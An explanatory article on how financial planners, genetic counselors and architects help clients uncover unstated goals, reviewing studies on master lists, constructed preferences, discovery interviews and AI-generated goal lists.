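# What professional advisors do when clients cannot state their goals, and lessons for AI

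## Why clients often cannot say what they want

Goal elicitation is any procedure an advisor or computer program uses to find out what a client wants the advice to achieve. When asked directly, many clients leave out some of what they want or name something they don't want, even though they answer in good faith. Financial planners, genetic counselors and architects have each developed their own ways of helping such clients, and developers of AI assistants now face the same problem.

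A financial planner helps a person or household decide how to save, invest, spend and give away money, and what insurance to buy. Clients often arrive with a narrow question, such as whether they can afford to retire at 62. To answer it, the planner has to learn what the money is for, who else depends on it, and how large a loss the client could tolerate without selling. A wrong guess may go unnoticed for years, and by the time a couple discovers that neither of them wanted the retirement they saved for, it is too late to save differently.

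Genetic counselors are health professionals trained in both genetics and counseling. People see one because of a pregnancy, a run of cancers in the family or a child's unexplained illness, and they come to learn about the risk and the available tests. The counselor must find out what the client wants to know and what they would do with a result. Some mistakes are permanent, because a client who learns that they carry a gene variant for an untreatable disease cannot unlearn it. The result also affects siblings and children who did not ask for it.

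An architect designs a building and often oversees its construction. To design a house, a clinic or a school, the architect has to learn what people will do there each day, what the budget is and what limits the site imposes. The architect and client record this in a brief (called a "program" in the United States), which states what the building must do for the client. Moving a wall on a drawing costs almost nothing compared with moving it after it is built.

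### Five reasons a goal goes unstated

The simplest reason is that clients forget goals they already have. For example, a student choosing a summer job writes down pay, prestige and the chance of a permanent offer. She remembers that location matters to her too only when she sees "near family or friends" on somebody else's list.

Other goals do not exist yet when the advisor asks for them. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes an experiment in which people rated how bad deaths from 34 causes were, as multiples of a standard loss to society. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The average multipliers for a death caused by alcohol were 0.91 and 0.89, so the first group in effect valued that death at $910,000 and the second at $8,900. The two groups agreed closely on which deaths were worse, with a correlation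 of 0.94 between their averages, but they seem to have had no dollar figure in mind. Gregory and colleagues allow that other explanations are possible. Still, a planner who asks a 35-year-old what income she will want at 70 is asking for a similar kind of number, and she will probably give one even if she had none in mind.

Some goals are too painful or embarrassing to say. *Patient values in patient-provider communication* gives an example from outside the three professions, in conversations between oncologists and patients who were considering early trials of new cancer drugs. Patients asked about side effects, sometimes several times, where they might have stated a worry or a wish. One asked, "But is that fatigue really extreme?" When a patient did voice a worry, the oncologist tended to explain more about the trial. A transcript can't show why a patient asked a question instead of making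 a statement. Fear is a likely reason, though some patients may have thought a medical consultation was no place for wishes.

A client can also state two goals without saying how to rank them, which the advisor needs to know. The survey *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* asked about 800 adult patients in family practices to rate what mattered to them in care at the end of life. The median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. Patients who saw that pursuing one may mean giving up some of the other should have rated one higher and the other lower, but the ratings show no such pattern. Sometimes the conflict is between people. A client may ask for a genetic test because her sister wants it, without having worked out whether she wants it herself.

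Finally, clients hold back goals that they think are none of the advisor's business. Someone might ask an architect for an extra bedroom without mentioning that it is for a father with dementia, because they consider that a family matter. An architect who knew would think about the route to the bathroom at night, the locks and the stairs. People who come to genetic counseling without a clear idea of what it offers may likewise not mention goals that the counselor could help with.

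These reasons overlap, and they look alike to the advisor because in each case the client stops talking. But they call for different help. For example, a reminder won't help a client who is ashamed, nor will patience help one who thinks the subject is out of bounds.

### How much people leave out

Forgetting is the easiest of the five to measure, because a researcher can show people the goals they left out and ask whether those goals are theirs too. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies that did this with MBA students, using decisions the students had faced.

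The steps were nearly the same each time. Students first wrote down every goal that mattered to them in the decision. Then they saw a prepared master list of common goals and ticked all that applied to them. Next they matched each goal on their own list to the ticked goals that meant the same thing. Ticked goals with a match counted as self-generated, and the rest counted as only recognized. Finally, the students ranked or rated the goals by importance.

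In the first study, full-time students recalled choosing an MBA program. In the second, executives in a weekend program considered the same decision but gave their rankings about a week later, so that they would remember less clearly which goals had been their own idea. In the third, first-year students considered a decision they had not yet made, as they were still interviewing for summer internships. They had a week to think and were told to return to the question several times and consult other people. They also received a reminder halfway through.

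| | Study 1: choice of MBA program | Study 2: same, weekend executives | Study 3: summer internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the analysis | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Goals on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Ticked as relevant (average) | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Self-generated (average) | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Only recognized (average) | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

People named about half of the goals they later said mattered, and a week of thinking did not close the gap. Study 3 had no comparison group that went without the week, so the extra time may have helped a little. The missing goals included important ones. In the first study, 71% of students failed to name at least one of their own top five goals, and 10% missed their most important one. In the second study, after a week's delay, those figures were 79% and 35%. On a scale of 1 to 9, the internship students gave an average rating of 7.4 to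 the goals they had named and 6.8 to those they had only recognized.

In the first study, Bond and colleagues did not find that students who wrote the fewest goals recognized the most, as would be expected if students had just been lazy when they wrote their lists. There is also evidence against the possibility that students ticked extra goals to look thorough. The studies were anonymous, and in the third one students gave an average rating of 2.9 to a bogus goal that the researchers had added to the rating task, "allows me to mentor other employees," which nobody had named and which was not on the master list. The researchers also compared the recognized goals with a real one from the list that averaged only 4.7, but that comparison is weaker evidence because only five students had ticked the low-scoring goal, so a low average was to be expected.

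Students also matched their own entries to the list generously. One student, for example, matched a wish for multicultural coworkers to "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers." This biased the result in the other direction, making the gap narrower than it would have been with stricter matching.

The MBA students were articulate and knew these decisions well. That makes the result more striking, but it also leaves open how far it holds for a frightened patient or a first-time homebuilder. Bond and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only the goals people listed, and did not test whether people who overlook goals go on to choose badly.

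Their paper adds a case from business. In 1995 Keeney began helping Seagate Software, a new company formed from about a dozen acquired firms, to work out its goals. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and their own ambitions, and sent each a written list to correct. Together they produced 39 specific goals. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. These were motivated people with plenty of time and a skilled interviewer. But the evidence that they shared all 39 goals is weaker than in the student studies, because they agreed to the combined list as a group at a presentation and did not tick the goals one by one in private.

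Psychologists distinguish recall, producing something from memory with little more than a question to go on, from recognition, judging something in front of you. Recall depends heavily on cues. A related word or idea brings back items that a person could not produce a minute earlier, so people miss many of their goals when nothing prompts them.

In a follow-up study, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) had 94 students list their goals for buying a poster, showed them 36 possible goals, and asked why they had not listed the ones they now ticked. Of the 78 usable answers, about 49% attributed the omissions to thinking too narrowly ("got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things"), about 36% to not thinking hard enough, and only 6% to being unable to put the goals into words.

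People's reports about their own memory are unreliable, so the researchers also went back to the 2008 data and sorted each master list into four categories. If goals came to mind regardless of category, students in the first study should have named about 1.8 goals in their best category and 1.4 in their worst, but they named 2.6 and 0.6. Bond and colleagues read this as a sign that people get stuck in one part of a problem. The calculation probably overstates the effect, because each student's best category is defined as the one in which they named the most goals, and that category would beat the average even by chance. A fairer test is to prompt people category by category and see whether they name more goals. The discussion of remedies covers this test.

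### Means and ends

A complete list of goals can still mislead, because some goals matter only for the sake of others. A fundamental goal is something a person wants for itself in the situation at hand, while a means goal is useful because it helps to achieve another goal. Bond and colleagues give the example of a student who wants to "increase my knowledge." If the student wants knowledge in order to earn a higher salary, then salary is the fundamental goal, and a course that teaches little but impresses employers would meet it. The same course would not help a student who wants knowledge because she enjoys it.

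The same words can therefore express either kind of goal, and only the client can settle which. An advisor needs fundamental goals to compare options and means goals to help think of them. The 2008 studies counted the two kinds together, so they don't show which kind people forget more. Written instructions don't reliably separate them either. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert told GPT-4o Mini, a small and now dated language model, to list only fundamental goals for organizations, but it still listed means goals.

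### Finding goals or making them

The explanations above assume that clients already have goals. A rival view in psychology is that people often form a preference while someone is asking about it. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) illustrates the difference with a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, and the second calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." In the same way, someone who constructs a preference has no answer to retrieve before the question is asked.

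The main evidence is that two ways of asking, which ought to give the same answer, give opposite ones. In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets with chips worth 25 cents each. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. On average both are worth exactly 9 chips:

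(11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9 and (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9

When the gamblers had to pick one bet, they split about evenly. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the long shot. Even among those who had just picked the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. Slovic's explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the amounts of money, so people start from the 79 chips and don't adjust downward far enough.

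Economists tried hard to eliminate this result with larger stakes and better controls, and mostly failed. It did disappear in experimental markets where people faced the same kind of choice repeatedly, got feedback and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. Advisors' clients seldom get that kind of practice, because almost nobody retires or builds a house repeatedly.

The effect also appears outside gambling. Slovic reports a problem about two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people were asked to choose between them, 67% took the program that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the programs equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would have chosen the program that saved more lives. An official who wanted to know what the public values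 could therefore get either result, depending on how they asked.

Slovic expects people to construct their preferences when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a career, a home or a surgical treatment. Clients bring similar decisions to the three professions.

It is not clear how the two readings fit together. The preference experiments mostly measure how much people value one thing against another, whereas Bond and colleagues asked which things matter to people at all. Someone can remember caring about both money and safety without having settled how much of one they would trade for the other. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) takes a similar position, that people hold basic values and must work out from them what they want in a particular case. On that account, clients retrieve many of their goals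 from memory but construct much of the ranking. The student data are compatible with this. A week later, the goals students had recognized on a list still ranked close to the ones they had generated themselves (5.8 against 5.1 on average, within each student's top ten), so ticking them was more than a passing whim. But the studies cannot rule out that the list itself gave students some of those goals and that the effect lasted a week.

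The two readings lead advisors to work differently. If the goals already exist, the advisor's job is to jog the client's memory, and the danger is that some goals will be missed. The advisor can ask about many areas, offer reminders, and trust the client to recognize a real goal. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Knowing What You Want* (1988), describe this approach as assuming that questions are neutral tools that bring out what people feel without adding to it.

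If the client is forming the goal during the conversation, no question is neutral. The client may adopt a hint at the "correct" response as their own, and a request for a precise figure can make a vague feeling look like a firm opinion. A careful advisor will therefore ask about the same thing in more than one way and treat a contradiction as a sign that the client has not decided yet. There is no hidden true answer to check the result against, so the advisor has to be able to defend the process. Gregory and colleagues say that people who elicit values should work like architects building something defensible, rather than archaeologists uncovering what is already there. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whom Slovic discusses, argued that a physician who lays out the options and asks the patient to choose is helping to form the preference, and should do so knowingly and without taking over.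 The same skill can be abused, and Fischhoff and colleagues point out that advertisers and politicians work on the same factors that counselors need to understand.

### What is asked, and who asks

Because a person carries out every technique that a planner, counselor or architect uses, it is hard to know what an AI system could take over. The answer depends on whether each technique works because of what the advisor asks or shows, or because of who is asking. A machine can copy a question, a list or a sequence of drawings more easily than a license, a shared history with the client, or the fact that another human being is listening. The ideal experiment to test this would keep the words the same and change who says them.

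The master list, more than the advisor, seems to help people recover forgotten goals. The MBA students worked through theirs on paper, without an advisor to draw out the missing goals. At Seagate, executives had a skilled interviewer and still named only about a third of the goals that the group later endorsed.

Even for painful goals, whether clients say what they want may depend on more than trust. The oncology study, *Patient values in patient-provider communication*, also examined conversations after the introduction of an online tool that helps patients sort out their values. In those conversations, oncologists generally told patients outright that they had a choice and should decide by what was important to them, and longer discussions of values often followed. Patients were talking to an oncologist both before and after the tool was introduced, so the asker's profession cannot explain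 the change. The different wording may explain it, or the tool may have prepared the patients. Some clients may also find it harder to speak to a human listener, and would rather type an embarrassing goal into a form than say it to someone's face.

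## A list of common goals in financial planning

A planner needs only a sheet of paper to try the master list. Sin, Murphy and Lamas (2019), researchers at the investment firm Morningstar, adapted the idea from the studies of MBA students and wrote a list for investors. The client first writes down her three most important financial goals, in order. She then sees them mixed at random into a list of 17 common investor goals and ranks all 20.

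The 17 goals on the list include buying a house, paying for the children's college, starting a business, and being "better off than my peers." Three concern retirement: retiring early, moving somewhere else, and feeling secure about money. Earlier surveys had found that most people name retirement as their main goal, and the researchers wanted to know what people meant by that.

Denise, an invented client, is a 51-year-old bookkeeper with two grown sons. She lists her goals as "grow my wealth," "retirement" and "a new roof." Her planner can't do much with the first, because it doesn't specify how much wealth she wants, by when, or for what. Going through the longer list of common goals, Denise skips the dream vacation and the new business and chooses "to not be a financial burden to my family as I grow older." She paid part of her mother's nursing home bills for four years and doesn't want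 her sons to do the same for her. She ranks this goal first, and "grow my wealth" drops to sixth.

Growing her wealth was a means goal, and Denise has now found the end it served. Her planner will now look at insurance for long-term care and at how much she should keep in safe investments. Once she can cover the likely cost of care, there will be less reason to seek high returns. The new goal also needs explaining, because Denise may be thinking only of her sons' money, or also of the weekends they would spend looking after her.

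For that reason *Mining for Goals*, a guide for advisors by Murphy, Lamas and Sin, presents the list as a way to start a conversation and warns that it does not settle what a client's goals are. Its worksheet takes less work than the exercise in the experiment. The client writes down three goals of her own, ticks at most five on a printed list, and chooses a new top three from both. She can also cross out the ones she cares about least. The instructions suggest that she write her first three goals without the advisor watching, so that she won't be embarrassed to change her mind later.

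### What people changed

Sin and colleagues tested the full exercise in September 2018 on a panel that the University of Southern California recruits by home address to represent American households. Of the 409 non-retired adults who received the exercise, they excluded 102 who did not finish, took too long or gave frivolous answers. The task took a median of about eight minutes.

After weighting the remaining 307 answers to match the non-retired population, they found that 26% of people had a new top goal after seeing the list. Half changed at least one of their top two goals, and 73% changed at least one of their top three. The list mostly did not steer people away from saving for old age, though the researchers had worried that it might. Retirement was the most common first answer, and Murphy and colleagues report that only 16% of the people who gave it switched to another goal.

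The published results list the new top goals of 81 people who changed theirs. Twenty-six chose "to feel secure about my finances now" and 15 chose Denise's goal of not being a burden, which together make up about half of the changes.

The ten people who had first chosen growing their wealth ended up with seven different goals. Four chose feeling secure now. The other six each chose something different: not being a burden, starting a business, leaving an inheritance, retiring early, leaving work for something they loved, or being better off than their peers. A planner who took "grow wealth" at face value might have given all ten similar portfolios, even though someone who wants to retire early may need the money within a few years, while an inheritance can stay invested for decades.

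Sin and colleagues also say that 27% of the people who changed their top goal made it more specific. That count is generous because it includes all 22 people who moved away from "grow wealth" or "save more." Seven of them chose feeling secure now, which a planner also could not act on without asking more questions.

A second study, with 729 other people from the same survey, compared two ways of ranking the 17 goals. One group simply put them in order. The other used a method from market research called best-worst scaling, in which a person sees four goals at a time, picks the most and the least important, and repeats this 25 times with different sets of four. Each goal then gets a score:

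(times picked as most important − times picked as least important) / times shown

If a goal appears six times and the person picks it as most important four times and as least important once, it scores (4 − 1) / 6 = 0.5. The method is appealing because nobody has to keep 17 goals in mind at once.

On average the two methods produced nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (identical orders would give 1). The same three goals ranked highest under both methods, and the same three ranked lowest. The largest differences were in the middle. The dream vacation fell from seventh under plain ranking to 14th under the elaborate method, and caring for aging parents rose from 14th to ninth. The researchers conclude that plain ranking is good enough.

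It is good enough for describing a population. But a planner sees one client at a time, and because each participant used only one method, the averages can't show whether a particular client would rank the goals in the same order with both. They also can't show whether people really cared more about their parents than about the vacation. Until somebody tests that, a planner might ask again when a client's choice between a treat and a duty is close.

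### How much of the change came from the list

The first study had no group that ranked its goals twice without seeing a list. Some people would have changed their minds anyway, because they had a few more minutes to think or because they ranked 20 goals carelessly. This matters most for the 73% figure, which near ties and inattention would raise because a person counts as changed if any one of three goals is replaced.

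The researchers also used a keyword-matching program to decide when two differently worded goals were the same. The program sensibly treated "retirement" and "to feel secure about my finances in retirement" as one goal, but this meant that people who first wrote "retirement" could switch to a more specific retirement goal without counting as changed. People who first wrote "pay off debt" had no similar option, because the list contained no goal about debt. That may partly explain why 27% of those who put debt first changed their top goal, compared with 16% for retirement. The program could also count a change where there was none. It put "happiness" in a leftover category, so a person who moved from "happiness" to "to stop working and do something I love" would count as changed even if that was what they had meant all along.

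Sin and colleagues did not check a month later whether the new goals had lasted, or draw up plans from the old and new goals to see which served people better. They acknowledge the related limitation that participants were not making decisions with their own money. Their study is good evidence that a client's first answer is unreliable, but much weaker evidence that the second answer is better.

### Headings, examples and a warning

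Planners can also prompt clients without showing them a full list. In the 2010 follow-up to their work with MBA students, Bond and colleagues tested simpler prompts in three experiments. Each experiment ended with a master list, so the researchers could see which goals people had still missed.

The first experiment followed 20 doctoral students who were choosing a dissertation topic. Without help, they listed an average of 7.25 goals. On a second try, they saw headings such as "personal objectives after graduating" and added an average of 4.5 goals, which they rated about as important as the first ones (7.3 against 7.7 out of 9). Each student still found about nine more goals on the master list afterward. Because the headings came with a second try, the experiment could not show which of the two had helped.

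In the second experiment, 158 MBA students had one chance to list their goals for choosing a program. Some got blank lines, some got five headings such as "professional benefits" and "personal costs," and others got four sample goals followed by blank lines.

| Version | Goals listed (average) | Goals missed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Headings | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Sample goals | 10.5, after a correction for the samples | 10.8 |

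Students with headings wrote more but missed just as many goals. They seem to have split their goals into more specific ones without adding many new ones. Students who saw sample goals did worse, missing about three more goals than students with blank lines.

Memory researchers call this effect part-list cueing. Seeing some items from a set can make the others harder to recall. The samples may have made it worse, because three of the four were about prestige (school reputation, school ranking and faculty reputation). The other was core marketing quality. A student who starts with these is likely to keep thinking about prestige. A heading like "personal costs" directs attention to a part of the decision the student may have neglected, without supplying an answer to fixate on.

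A master list also consists of examples, but it is less risky because the client sees it after trying to list her own goals, and it covers nearly everything. She mostly has to recognize her goals rather than recall them. A planner who opens a meeting with "some people want to travel, others want to help their kids" is doing something closer to what failed in the experiment.

In the third experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 goals for a summer internship and then received one of six requests to extend the list. Five of the requests began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant goals at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more without much extra effort.

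| Request | Goals added (average) | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, then add any under four headings | 3.56 | 81.4% |

With the warning alone, students added five times as many goals, which suggests that most had stopped because they thought they were finished. Adding headings to the warning made no reliable difference. Higher targets did bring in more goals, though students told to find nine found about five. Students rated the added goals about as highly as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28). The second experiment showed that a longer list is not always more complete, and these students too found many more goals on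 the master list afterward.

The Morningstar study had no comparison group, and the table's first row is also the closest substitute. When students only looked at their lists again, four out of five added nothing, so a second look alone is less likely to explain why a quarter of investors changed their top goal. The comparison is loose, because adding a goal is different from reordering goals. A list of 17 may also work partly as a warning, because people can see at a glance how much they left out.

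These prompts worked on paper and online, without an advisor. Bond and colleagues suggest that the client first list her goals alone, then try to roughly double the number, perhaps with the help of headings, and look at a master list only at the end. An advisor, if there is one, can then ask why each goal matters. If Denise's planner had asked why "grow my wealth" mattered to her, Denise might have thought of her sons without any list.

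### Finding a goal or picking one up

Sin and colleagues compare their list to a restaurant menu, which helps people recognize what they want to eat. But if preferences are partly constructed, as the experiments on bets and highway safety suggest, some clients will form new goals as they read the list.

The two most popular new goals raise this suspicion because hardly anyone would deny wanting to feel secure or to avoid being a burden to their family. In the ranking study, people who had never written down goals of their own also put both in their top three. This could be because the goals are real and widespread, or because the wording appeals to everybody.

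A researcher could separate the two by leaving a popular goal off the list for half of the clients, or wording it more drily, and asking everyone again a month later. Clients should still choose a goal that is their own after a few weeks and a change of wording. The MBA students' recognized goals were stable over a week, but people who have chosen an MBA program have probably thought about that choice more than most people think about their finances.

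A recent experiment with chatbots gives another reason to wait before asking again. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice to people with real dilemmas. Before writing one piece of advice, some participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots were told not to promote any value or recommend a choice. The other participants read a fixed, AI-written text of considerations. On a questionnaire immediately afterward, those who had chatted gave more weight to their own interests, especially to values such as achievement and power, than those who had read the text. The difference was modest, between 0.31 and 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, and had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

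So even a conversation designed to be neutral can briefly change what people say matters to them. A printed list is more like the fixed text, which changed people's answers less than the chats did. The experiment can't rule out some effect from the text, because everyone at that stage either chatted with an AI or read its text. In the Morningstar exercise, people ranked their goals within minutes of seeing the list, when any such influence would be strongest. A planner could send the worksheet home with clients and ask for their final ranking at the next meeting.

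### Lists written by a language model

Bond and colleagues thought that no one would ever write a master list for most personal decisions. A language model can write one for any decision in seconds. Simon and Siebert measured the quality of such lists on six decisions for which experts had already published carefully developed sets of goals. The decisions included evacuating large buildings, assessing junior soldiers and choosing which early-stage drugs to develop. Simon and Siebert asked GPT-4o Mini for two lists per decision, one with a simple request and one with detailed guidance. They then scored the 12 lists on nine qualities and had experts who wrote the original papers check the scores.

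The lists were easy to understand, with a median score of 6.25 out of 7, but incomplete, with a median completeness score of 2.75 and a range of 1.5 to 6. The lists for evacuating buildings left out the risk to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives, and those for self-driving cars left out speed and comfort. The best result was for a decision about military energy supplies, possibly because the experts had drawn their goals from public documents that the model may also have learned from. Ralph Keeney, who developed the evacuation goals, was more positive, calling the two lists for his problem "better than most individuals could create."

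Better instructions did little to make the model's lists more complete. The detailed request raised only 15 of the 54 scores and lowered six. For two of the decisions, Simon and Siebert then gave the model step-by-step advice on how to think of goals, along with an expert's critique of the first attempt. The model produced tidier lists of only six goals, but completeness rose from 3 to 4 in one case and fell from 5 to 4.5 in the other.

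Redundant entries and means goals spoil a formal analysis, but they matter less to a planner, because a client can skip them as she reads the list. A missing goal is worse, because she is reading the list to find goals she did not think of. The results probably understate what newer models can do. They also come from organizations' decisions. Simon and Siebert avoided personal decisions because people differ so much that no credible expert list exists for comparison. For someone like Denise, a fairer test would be whether she still thinks of important goals that the machine's list lacks.

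She would have to write them down first. Simon and Siebert give the same advice because they fear that people will otherwise anchor on the machine's suggestions. A study in *Just-In-Time Objectives* (2025) illustrates this worry. It showed 205 people three AI-generated objectives in random order and let them write their own if none was right, but almost nobody did. The researchers take this as a sign that the suggestions were relevant. That may be true, but people also accept ready-made answers to save effort, and the result would look the same in either case.

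The evidence is clearer when a machine writes the goals outright. In *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), 470 American adults wrote a reflection on the past year. Some then wrote three personal goals based on it. For the others, the language model GPT-5.2 wrote three goals from the reflection, and the participants copied them out word for word. The AI's goals scored higher on a scale that rewards goals for being specific, measurable and tied to a date (4.7 against 3.7 out of 5). But participants agreed less that these goals reflected what they truly wanted (4.9 against 6.3 out of 7). Of the 332 who answered again two weeks later, 73% of those who had written their own goals said they had acted on at least two of them, compared with 47% of those given goals by the AI.

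Those participants could not reject or reword anything, but a client with a master list chooses and ranks the goals, so the list might not do the same damage. It would still help if the planner asked Denise to put her new goal into her own words before adding it to the plan. Chi and colleagues found that the feeling of owning a goal weakened most among people with little confidence in their abilities, who may also be the most likely to ask for help setting one.

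## The discovery interview in financial planning

Financial planners hold a discovery interview, an early meeting in which they ask about a client's life, values and hopes as well as her bank accounts. Unlike a worksheet the client fills in alone, the interview lets the planner ask follow-up questions when she hesitates or contradicts herself. But the planner also chooses what to follow up on and turns the answers into a plan, so the planner's own preferences can influence it.

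In the United States, the Certified Financial Planner Board of Standards (CFP Board), which certifies planners, sets rules for this stage. CFP Board's *Identifying and Selecting Goals and Analyzing Course(s) of Action* (2019) lists the steps in order. The planner first learns about the client's personal and financial circumstances, because CFP Board holds that a planner must understand these before helping with goals. The planner then discusses that assessment with the client, helps her identify possible goals, and explains how pursuing one would affect the others. Their discussion includes assumptions about life expectancy, inflation, taxes and investment returns. Finally, the planner helps her choose and rank her goals, and must discuss any that seem unrealistic.

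CFP Board's *Interpreting the Practice Standard for Identifying and Selecting Goals* (2020) applies the standard to a hypothetical couple. Tania, 43, and Bonnie, 45, tell their planner, Scott, that they want to have $70,000 in about five years for the down payment on a small beach condo in South Carolina, and to retire at 65 on $75,000 a year in today's dollars. They have $50,000 in savings, $100,000 in retirement accounts and $15,000 of high-interest credit card debt. They once sold a riskier portfolio when the market was low and have invested cautiously for the last 11 years.

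CFP Board treats the two goals as information about the couple, and the goals they eventually select may be different, so Scott can't just write these down and start calculating. If prices rise by 3% a year, buying what $75,000 buys today will take about $144,000 by the time Tania is 65. The mortgage and upkeep on the condo would come out of the same income as their retirement savings. Once they see this, they might postpone the condo, work longer, or decide to pay off the credit card first, a goal neither of them had mentioned.

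### Questions about ordinary days

The standard leaves Scott to decide what to ask. In *Finding and Funding a Good Life* (2022), Benjamin Felix, a portfolio manager at the Canadian firm PWL Capital, suggests questions for several common decisions. He suggests that people who want a cottage imagine a trip there from beginning to end and consider how they would spend most of their time, who would do the maintenance, and which of the children would inherit the place. Someone thinking of buying a home might ask herself whether she enjoys repair work, and someone seeking a higher income might ask herself whether she would work three more hours a day for it.

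Felix focuses on ordinary days because people tend to overestimate how much a purchase will change their lives. He cites research in which people expected to enjoy driving a luxury car more than a cheap one, but drivers' actual experience was no different. German data show a similar error among people moving from renting to owning a home.

This problem differs from an unstated goal because Tania and Bonnie can readily say they want the condo, and mean it, but still be wrong about what it will do for them. A master list would not reveal this mistake, because a client can tick "to buy a house" without imagining what living there would be like. Felix's questions might reveal it, but the research behind them is about happiness and does not test whether clients who answer them make better decisions.

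Planners also ask about a client's history with money. Scott would want to know why Tania and Bonnie sold at the bottom of the market. If they panicked, they may do so again, but if they needed cash because one of them had lost her job, the sale is weak evidence of how they react to losses. A planner who asked Denise how her family had paid for her mother's old age would have heard about the nursing home bills, and probably about her sons soon afterward. Brad Klontz, a financial psychologist, studies what he calls money scripts, the beliefs about money that people often pick up in childhood. A client's history with money could plausibly explain a goal, but the evidence that asking about it leads to better plans is mainly planners' experience.

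### Kinder's three questions

The best-known discovery questions come from George Kinder, who started out as a tax accountant in the 1970s and became the leading figure in a movement called life planning. Glencoe's *Business and Personal Finance* (2007), a textbook, contrasts life planners with traditional planners, who start from goals such as college or retirement and tell people how to save for them. Kinder starts with three imagined situations:

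1. You have enough money for all your needs, now and in the future. How would you live, and what would you change?
2. A doctor tells you that you have five to ten years left. You won't feel sick, but you won't know when death is coming. What will you do?
3. You have one day left. What did you miss? Who did you not get to be, and what did you not get to do?

According to Money Magazine's *3 questions to put you on the right track* (2008), the first question gets people thinking about possibilities, and the other two help them find their priorities. The second adds a deadline, so clients have to decide what can't wait. The third leaves no time to act, so they can only name what has been missing.

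Harvard Magazine's *Your Money, or Your Life?* (2008) retells Kinder's story of a client who wanted "more than anything" to buy an investment property north of Boston. He mentioned the building in his answers to the first two questions. On the third, he thought hard, left it out, and said he wanted a better relationship with his six-year-old son. Kinder offered to find him five extra hours a week to spend with the boy. Earning the money for the building would have taken away at least that much time.

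The third question is a quick way to separate means from ends, because a client with one day to live has no reason to mention a building he wanted only for the rent. But it also excludes ends that need time, such as Denise's wish not to burden her sons when she is old, and most clients will live for decades. Kinder's client may have discovered that he never really cared about the building, or he may have left it out only because no building would matter to him with one day left.

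Get Rich Slowly's *George Kinder* (2009) reports Kinder's claim that 90% of answers to the third question involve family or relationships. These may be what people care about most, or what anyone thinks of when imagining their last day, much as a question about price made gamblers think about the size of the prize. A researcher could ask half of a group of clients the third question, ask the other half plainly what is missing from their lives, and check a year later which group still stood by its answers.

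Kinder thinks the listener matters too. He says a client who has always wanted to play guitar like Eric Clapton is used to people laughing and changing the subject back to retirement and college funds. Yet the questions can affect people without a private meeting. The blogger at Get Rich Slowly, who had heard Kinder speak, found answering them unexpectedly emotional. His answer to the first question was about writing less and without a schedule, and his answer to the last was about not having spent more time with his wife. Money Magazine printed the questions for readers to answer by themselves.

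All of this evidence is testimony, some of it from a man who teaches the method to other planners. The common claim that such interviews build trust also rests on testimony. Clients plausibly trust someone who has listened to them talk about their children and their regrets, but neither Kinder's stories nor the blogger's answers include a comparison with clients who had an ordinary first meeting.

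### What a risk questionnaire leaves out

Many firms use a risk-tolerance questionnaire to match clients with investments. The client typically gives her age, income and investment experience, says how long she can leave the money invested, and chooses what she would do if her portfolio lost, say, a fifth of its value. The firm converts her answers into a score, which it uses to suggest how much of her portfolio to hold in stocks. In a guide to the planning process, the financial technology company SmartAsset says a planner should learn about a client's health, family, values, expectations and goals as well as her risk tolerance.

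The questionnaire is quick, and every client answers the same questions. But the score doesn't show what the client wants the money for. Denise could have the same score as a neighbor of her age and income who wants to leave an inheritance. Kinder's client could have answered every question accurately without mentioning his son.

The score also cannot show whether a client would change her mind if she knew the consequences. Tania and Bonnie would probably score as cautious investors. A planner who followed the score would leave their savings mostly in bonds and cash, which might leave them unable to retire at 65. They might accept more risk once they understood that, or they might prefer to work until 68. The planner has to explain the trade-off and ask which they prefer.

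### A test without an interviewer

Morningstar and PWL Capital tested whether a framework from positive psychology, the study of what makes life go well, could help people identify what the firms call deeper goals. Felix's *Goals Survey Summary* (2022) describes the design. Between March and August 2022, podcast listeners, PWL clients and members of the public completed three steps in a fixed order. First, they imagined the life they wanted and listed the financial goals needed for it. The instructions were to name ends, such as feeling financially secure, rather than means, such as a $10,000 emergency fund. Next, they tried to double the length of their list. Finally, they saw six components of well-being (positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning, accomplishment and vitality, or PERMA-V) and added any further goals.

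The 310 people who finished took 49 minutes on average and produced 2,394 goals, nearly eight each. Three quarters of the participants were between 25 and 44. Murphy reports in *Morningstar* that they were also wealthier, more often male and better informed about finance than the general population.

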